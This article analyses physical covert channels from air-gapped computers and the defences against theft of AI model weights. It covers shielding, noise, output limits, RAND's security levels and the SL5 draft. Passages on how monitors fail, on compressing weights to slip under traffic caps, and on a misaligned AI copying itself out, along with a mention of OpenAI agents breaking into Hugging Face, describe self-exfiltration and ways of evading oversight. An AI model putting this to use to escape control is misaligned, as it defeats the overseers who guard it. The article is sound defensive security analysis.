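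Governments have also taken the threat seriously and kept quiet about it. A partly declassified NSA document uses the code name TEAPOT for the study and control of emissions that an enemy deliberately causes. In 1956 British intelligence worked out the settings of a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London by listening to it through a bugged telephone, which was a side channel rather than a covert channel. The public learned of this only in 1987, from the memoirs of the former MI5 officer Peter Wright.

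ESET's sample of 17 toolkits was not random, and even a random sample of that size could miss toolkits that use a physical channel. If 16% of all toolkits used one, a random sample of 17 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

Leaks are more informative because they don't depend on anyone detecting an attack. Three of ESET's 17 toolkits come from leaked CIA documents, and nobody has found them in use. Those three also relied on USB drives. The leaked NSA documents describe planted radios as well. Neither leak is known to have revealed a software-only channel in operation, which favours the first explanation. But the leaks cover only part of what two agencies were doing more than a decade ago.

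Better evidence would have to come from places where the two explanations predict different findings:

| Evidence | If the channels are impractical | If they go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of infected isolated computers | Only code for USB drives | Some code that makes components emit signals |
| Long-term radio and sound recordings at sensitive sites | Only accidental emissions | Repeated signals that match activity on an infected machine |
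| Sites that have eliminated removable drives | Attackers turn to insiders or planted hardware | Secrets get out with neither to explain it |
| Future leaks, trials and declassified files | More drives and hidden transmitters | Operations that used software-only channels |

Failure to find a covert channel would be evidence that none was used only if the investigators could have recognised one. A site could test this by secretly installing a harmless sender on one of its own machines and seeing whether the security team finds it. Without such tests, the practical explanation is the better supported one for ordinary espionage, but it is weaker for a rare operation against a small, very valuable secret.

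### Controlling drives and data links

ESET advises defenders to block the methods attackers have used before worrying about those only researchers have demonstrated. Disabling automatic execution and fixing the shortcut flaws would have hindered most of the 17 toolkits. Microsoft patched more than ten critical shortcut flaws in a decade, but someone has to carry each patch to an isolated computer, often on the same kind of drive that spreads the malware.

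Guri recounts that the US Defense Department banned flash drives from its computers after Agent.BTZ. Such a ban still leaves other media available. Manning said in court that she copied classified files to rewritable CDs.

The Japanese case is a rare public example of drive rules failing. The army already banned personal drives and required a virus scan at every use. Someone brought one in anyway, the headquarters registered it as official equipment, and nobody did the scans. Software that accepts only registered drives would have let this one through. A separate machine that scans every drive before releasing its files would have been more likely to catch the malware, since it was of a familiar type. The army now plans to record where each drive came from and to enforce the scans. The government has also ordered a survey of USB use in local authorities, according to Nakanishi (2026), in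 *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*.

A one-way data link, or data diode, can replace drives for routine transfers. It typically consists of an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can send data backwards. At least one product, the Dutch Fox DataDiode, has passed evaluation at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products.

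What a diode protects depends on its direction. A power station can send readings out through one without letting commands in, which protects the machinery but not the data. A site that holds secrets needs a diode that only lets data in, but malware can still arrive with the incoming files. A physical covert channel would be most useful to an attacker at a site that combines an inward-only link with a strict ban on drives.

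### Keeping receivers away

Sites that ban loudspeakers should remove microphones too, but removing microphones alone is not enough. Guri describes a way to use a computer's loudspeaker as a microphone, which could let two machines with speakers but no microphones exchange ultrasound.

A ban on phones and watches removes the receivers that people carry in without thinking. Airplane mode is not enough, because Guri's group has used a phone's compass as a receiver, and also its motion sensor, which picked up computer vibrations through a table. The ban does not stop somebody from hiding a receiver on purpose, and it depends on people following the rules, which they failed to do in Japan.

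Distance protects against eavesdropping equipment outside the room. Military sites keep "red" systems, which handle secrets in readable form, apart from "black" ones, which handle only encrypted or non-secret data. They also divide buildings into zones by how close an eavesdropper could get and how much the walls weaken a signal. NATO's emission standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. According to public summaries, the strictest is meant to protect against an eavesdropper about one metre away, and the other two against eavesdroppers about 20 and 100 metres away.

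### Shielding and secret limits

A shielded room keeps radio waves in if its door is shut and every cable and air vent is suitably protected. The NSA's published specification for such rooms, NSA 94-106, requires 100 decibels of protection against high-frequency radio waves, which means reducing their power by a factor of ten billion. Its requirements are much weaker for slowly changing magnetic fields, which are harder to block. The phone ban still matters in a shielded room, because someone could record a signal on a phone inside and carry it out.

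Power cables need filters where they enter a shielded room, or they will carry signals out through the shielding. A filter helps only if it blocks frequencies as low as those the malware produces, but many commercial filters are designed for higher-frequency interference.

Anyone can buy a shielded room and measure its shielding with a public method, IEEE 299. Much of what a designer would want to know about emissions is still classified, including the exact limits in SDIP-27. The United States has released its laboratory test standard, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, but blacked out the limits and much else. An AI company without government help can therefore buy certified equipment but can't fully check what the certificate guarantees.

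The few published tests of these measures are small. Guri's group, for example, tried copper foil, a metal cage and a phone's shielding case. Nobody appears to have published a test of software-generated signals in a complete, certified facility. Governments wrote the emission standards mainly to address accidental leaks, not deliberate signals.

### Noise and false alarms

A site can also drown out signals with random sound, radio noise or meaningless work for the processor. By Shannon's formula, once the signal is much weaker than the noise, ten times as much noise cuts the maximum data rate to about a tenth. A file that would have taken a month to leak then takes about ten months, but a key that would have taken ten seconds still leaks in about 100 seconds. Noise is therefore a better defence for large files than for passwords. Meaningless work wastes electricity and computing time, and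 radio jamming is illegal in many places without permission.

Guri identifies two weaknesses in detection. Sensors for suspicious emissions raise many false alarms, because every nearby computer and screen also gives off signals. Malware with high privileges can switch off or deceive software that monitors the computer for suspicious behaviour.

Even a low error rate produces too many false alarms when a detector monitors many computers. A detector that checks each of 500 computers once a minute and is wrong one time in a thousand would raise about 720 false alarms a day. Staff would soon stop investigating them, at a site that might never see a real transmission.

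The second weakness matters less for an AI agent inside a virtual machine. A monitor on the host can watch for unusual patterns of processor or memory use, and the agent can't interfere with it without escaping. Telling a deliberate pattern from ordinary heavy work would still be hard, and there is no published evidence on how well such a monitor would work.

### The evolved radio

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system using a physical covert channel. This is weak evidence about what current agents could do, because the agents in the known incidents had network routes and no reason to look for another route. They were not tested in air-gapped rooms with a receiver outside.

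*The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes the nearest example, which involved no language model. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. The program connected transistors on a board through electronic switches, measured each circuit's output, and made new variations of the ones that scored best. Some high-scoring circuits were amplifying radio waves from a nearby computer instead of generating their own signal, with the board's metal tracks serving as an aerial.

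The score depended only on the output, so a circuit could score as well by picking up a signal from its surroundings as by generating one. Bird and Layzell had not intended to build a radio, and a simulation that left out the surrounding room could not have produced this one. The experiment is good evidence that blind search can exploit physical effects its designers overlooked.

It is much weaker evidence that an AI system might find a way to leak data by accident. The circuit received a signal that was already there, whereas a covert channel needs a sender and a receiver that agree on what the signal means. Trial and error would find such a channel only if something rewarded successful reception. A modern agent could skip the trial and error by reading the published papers and writing the sending software, but it would still need a receiver within range.

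## What it would take to move model weights out

Even with a receiver in place, a spy or an AI agent has to stay unnoticed until the transfer is finished, and a large model's weights take far longer to send than a password.

### The transfer times

At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An ordinary office network can carry 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and at that rate sending the weights takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

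The table repeats the calculation for slower connections, for compressed copies of the same model, and for an encryption key.

| Rate | 1 byte per parameter (1 TB) | 4 bits per parameter (500 GB) | 1 bit per parameter (125 GB) | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes | Under a microsecond |
| Cap of 1 gigabyte per day | 1,000 days | 500 days | 125 days | Well under a second |
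| 1,000 bits per second | 250 years | 130 years | 32 years | 0.3 seconds |
| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years | 1,300 years | 320 years | 2.6 seconds |

The two slowest rates are from Guri's memory-radio channel, at three and seven metres. Sending the full terabyte would take 12 years even at the 21,000 bits per second that TEMPEST-LoRa reached across an office. Slow channels are therefore a far greater threat to keys and passwords than to weights.

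A thief can use a stolen key to decrypt a copy of the weights or get into an account that has access to them, but still has to move the terabyte of weights out by some faster route.

### Smaller and compressed models

Companies often run their models at reduced precision, with fewer bits per parameter, because this saves memory and reduces quality only slightly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, advises defenders to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits per parameter. It also recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, as a safety margin.

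A thief can accept heavier compression than a company can, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently straight away. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, and it lost only 1.6 percentage points on a test of general knowledge. But a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test what the compressed model could do.

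These compression ratios are measured against 16 bits per parameter, so they halve for a model already stored at 8 bits. An 80-fold reduction would shrink the trillion-parameter model to 12.5 gigabytes. Sending that would take less than two weeks under a cap of 1 gigabyte per day, but 32 years at 100 bits per second. Compression could therefore get around a loose limit on network traffic while most physical channels remained too slow to be useful.

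Small models are easier to steal. One with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each fills 4 gigabytes, which would take four days to send under the same cap, a year at 1,000 bits per second and ten years at 100. RAND warns that limiting the output rate may stop working as a defence if models of that size become dangerous.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, the limits can help even when an intruder is already inside. The intruder has to either send data fast enough to be noticed and blocked or stay under the limit and take longer. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder with extensive control would struggle to finish before somebody noticed.

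That depends on somebody looking. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, which makes the chance of completing a transfer of T days unnoticed

(1 − p)^T

If the daily chance of detection, p, is 1%, a theft that takes 1,000 days succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, but one that takes 125 days succeeds 28% of the time. Brown and colleagues assume a p of 0.1%, at which the 1,000-day theft succeeds 37% of the time. If monitoring is poor, a slow connection may only delay a patient attacker. Nobody has published a measured value of p.

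RAND suggests that companies facing state hackers use hardware to limit all network output to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. An intruder who controls a computer can change a limit set in its software, which is why RAND's limit is in hardware. For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years and a copy compressed to 125 gigabytes would take two and a half years. With RAND's tenfold safety margin, the limit falls to 5 gigabytes a year.

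Its experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

The objection is strongest for a model that serves the public. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, enough for three copies of the example model. An operator can set a much lower limit on each server, but the whole service still has to send out more data than the weights contain. A thief may try to hide the weights in that output.

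Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose having a separate, trusted computer check whether the model could plausibly have produced each reply. A compromised server has to change its replies to hide data in them, and the check would detect large changes. In tests on an openly available 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry hidden data. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

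One of the researchers works at Anthropic, but the team tested the method on open models and does not report using it in a commercial service. The paper's summary gives a false alarm rate below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%. For a service that sends millions of replies a day, that difference could mean many more false alarms. Research continues, for example in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026).

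### What the limits leave exposed

A limit on network traffic does not stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building. A fast portable drive can copy a terabyte in under 20 minutes. The limit also covers only the systems it is applied to, and organisations often have backups or research copies elsewhere that they have forgotten about. RAND's examples include Uber, which lost user data from backups kept in a less secure environment.

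Small secrets, such as keys, passwords and the methods a company uses to train its models, also get through. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods. A competitor with the right methods and enough computing power might not need the weights.

A limit on outbound data also cannot stop customers from training a new model on the answers they receive, a practice called distillation. The new model imitates the original without copying its weights, but it may be good enough for the customers' purposes, and the answers leave through a service that the company wants people to use.

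### The likeliest routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, in nine categories from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. It interviewed 32 experts and looked for real cases of each method. It included a method with no public cases only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several vouched for secret examples. This makes the list a better guide to real risks than a collection of laboratory demonstrations, though it doesn't show how often each method succeeds.

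Insiders arguably belong at the top of the list. They already have access, know where the copies are and may be able to carry the weights out on a disk. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND also knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. In both cases, someone authorized to hold a copy appears to have passed it on. Neither model was as closely guarded as the leading companies' best models are now.

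Stolen credentials rank close behind, because they make an outsider look like an insider. The hacking group Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, got sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung largely by deceiving people. A stolen password gives an attacker its owner's access, so one password isn't enough to copy the weights if no employee can copy them alone.

Attacks through suppliers are harder to prepare but can reach many companies at once. AI developers are unusually exposed because their software uses so many outside packages. RAND describes a case in which attackers slipped a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models. The package stole sensitive data from the computers that installed it.

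An intruder who breaks in over the network through a software flaw usually has to combine several of these methods, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The agents' speed is worrying for any company that relies on people to notice an intrusion.

Hypervisor escapes are not listed separately among RAND's 38 attack vectors and belong with other software flaws. They matter most when the weights share a server with someone else's virtual machine. RAND's third security level rules out such sharing by requiring dedicated machines. An intruder already inside the company could still use an escape to get from a less protected virtual machine to the host, as the attackers in the Huntress case tried to do.

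Physical channels are the least practical way to move the weights themselves. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through emissions, but that a leaked key could still undermine the weights' protection. It describes air gaps as a serious obstacle that attackers have often crossed, though it wrongly includes the unconfirmed badBIOS among its examples.

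One of its experts said that tests of secret government networks found unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. If that is typical, an attacker may do better to wait for somebody to connect an isolated network by accident than to build a transmitter.

This order is based on the public record, but many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the state operations they knew of had never become public.

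### Five security levels

RAND also defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the ones below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption, access logs, login with a second factor |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
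| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | No direct copying by staff, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Output limits in hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or in tamper-proof hardware, eight independent layers |

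A layer counts as independent only if it should still hold after all the others have failed. The earlier examples of barriers that share a part suggest that this test is hard to pass.

Protection against emissions begins at the fourth level, with simple steps such as keeping untrusted devices out of the room. The fifth level requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret government facilities. It also limits the data leaving the isolated network, in any form, to 50 gigabytes a month. A terabyte could leave in 20 months at that rate, but several people have to review and approve every transfer.

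The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought even the third level would hold against every attacker, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

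### What Anthropic reports, and who checks

In its fuller report of May 2025, Anthropic says its protections were meant to stop attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded hackers working for a state on a targeted operation, sophisticated insiders, and employees working for a foreign government. This scope is close to RAND's third level but covers a narrower range of insiders.

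Anthropic listed more than 100 new controls. An employee who needed access to weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the access expired. Company computers ran only approved programs. Partners that hosted its models had to apply equivalent controls. Security staff made up 5.2% of employees, and the company's minimum was 5%. Anthropic acknowledged that it still had exceptions and bypasses to remove, and said it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks. The measures have probably changed since.

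OpenAI said in 2023 that its approach was to give outsiders access to its best models over the internet without sharing the weights with anyone but Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That keeps the number of copies down, but it is little evidence of how well the company guards them.

Outsiders check some of this. Anthropic has been audited for several general security certificates, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and hires specialists to attack its systems. The certificates show that a company has a security programme and follows it, but not that a particular kind of attacker would fail to get the weights. Paid attacks come closer to testing that, especially if the testers start with an employee's access, as RAND recommends from the third level up. However, readers have to take the company's word for the results.

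There was still no settled method for such checks in mid-2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field needed most. Ways to audit AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and tamper-proof hardware for weights, which RAND had called for two years earlier, ranked eighth. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI companies, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. In its 2026 report, RAND writes only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

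### Work on the fifth level

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, called for a national effort in the United States to reach the highest level. A non-profit task force founded in March 2025 has since started turning the idea into a technical standard, with contributions from security staff at leading AI companies. It aims to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to.

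The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the standard, the whole development network is air-gapped. Within it, the weights sit in smaller enclaves that run only approved code, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. The racks also need shielding to the NSA specification for shielded rooms.

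The draft is mainly for a company whose models do most of their valuable work internally, by automating AI research. Such a company could keep its most capable model behind an air gap and serve other models to the public over the internet.

The drawbacks would still be large. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and training a model across several sites may become impossible if the sites can exchange large amounts of data only on disks. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a leading state. Today's AI chips also fall short of the draft's requirements, partly because their makers do not count physical attacks among the threats the chips should resist. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a company that waits until it needs them will not have them in time.

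The draft counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. It contains no measures specific to that threat, though many of the defences against states would also apply. Transferring the weights would take a model as long as it would take a human thief, and a limit enforced in hardware applies to both.

Human insiders may be the hardest threat to guard against. The draft calls for background checks, reference interviews and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government information or new legal powers.
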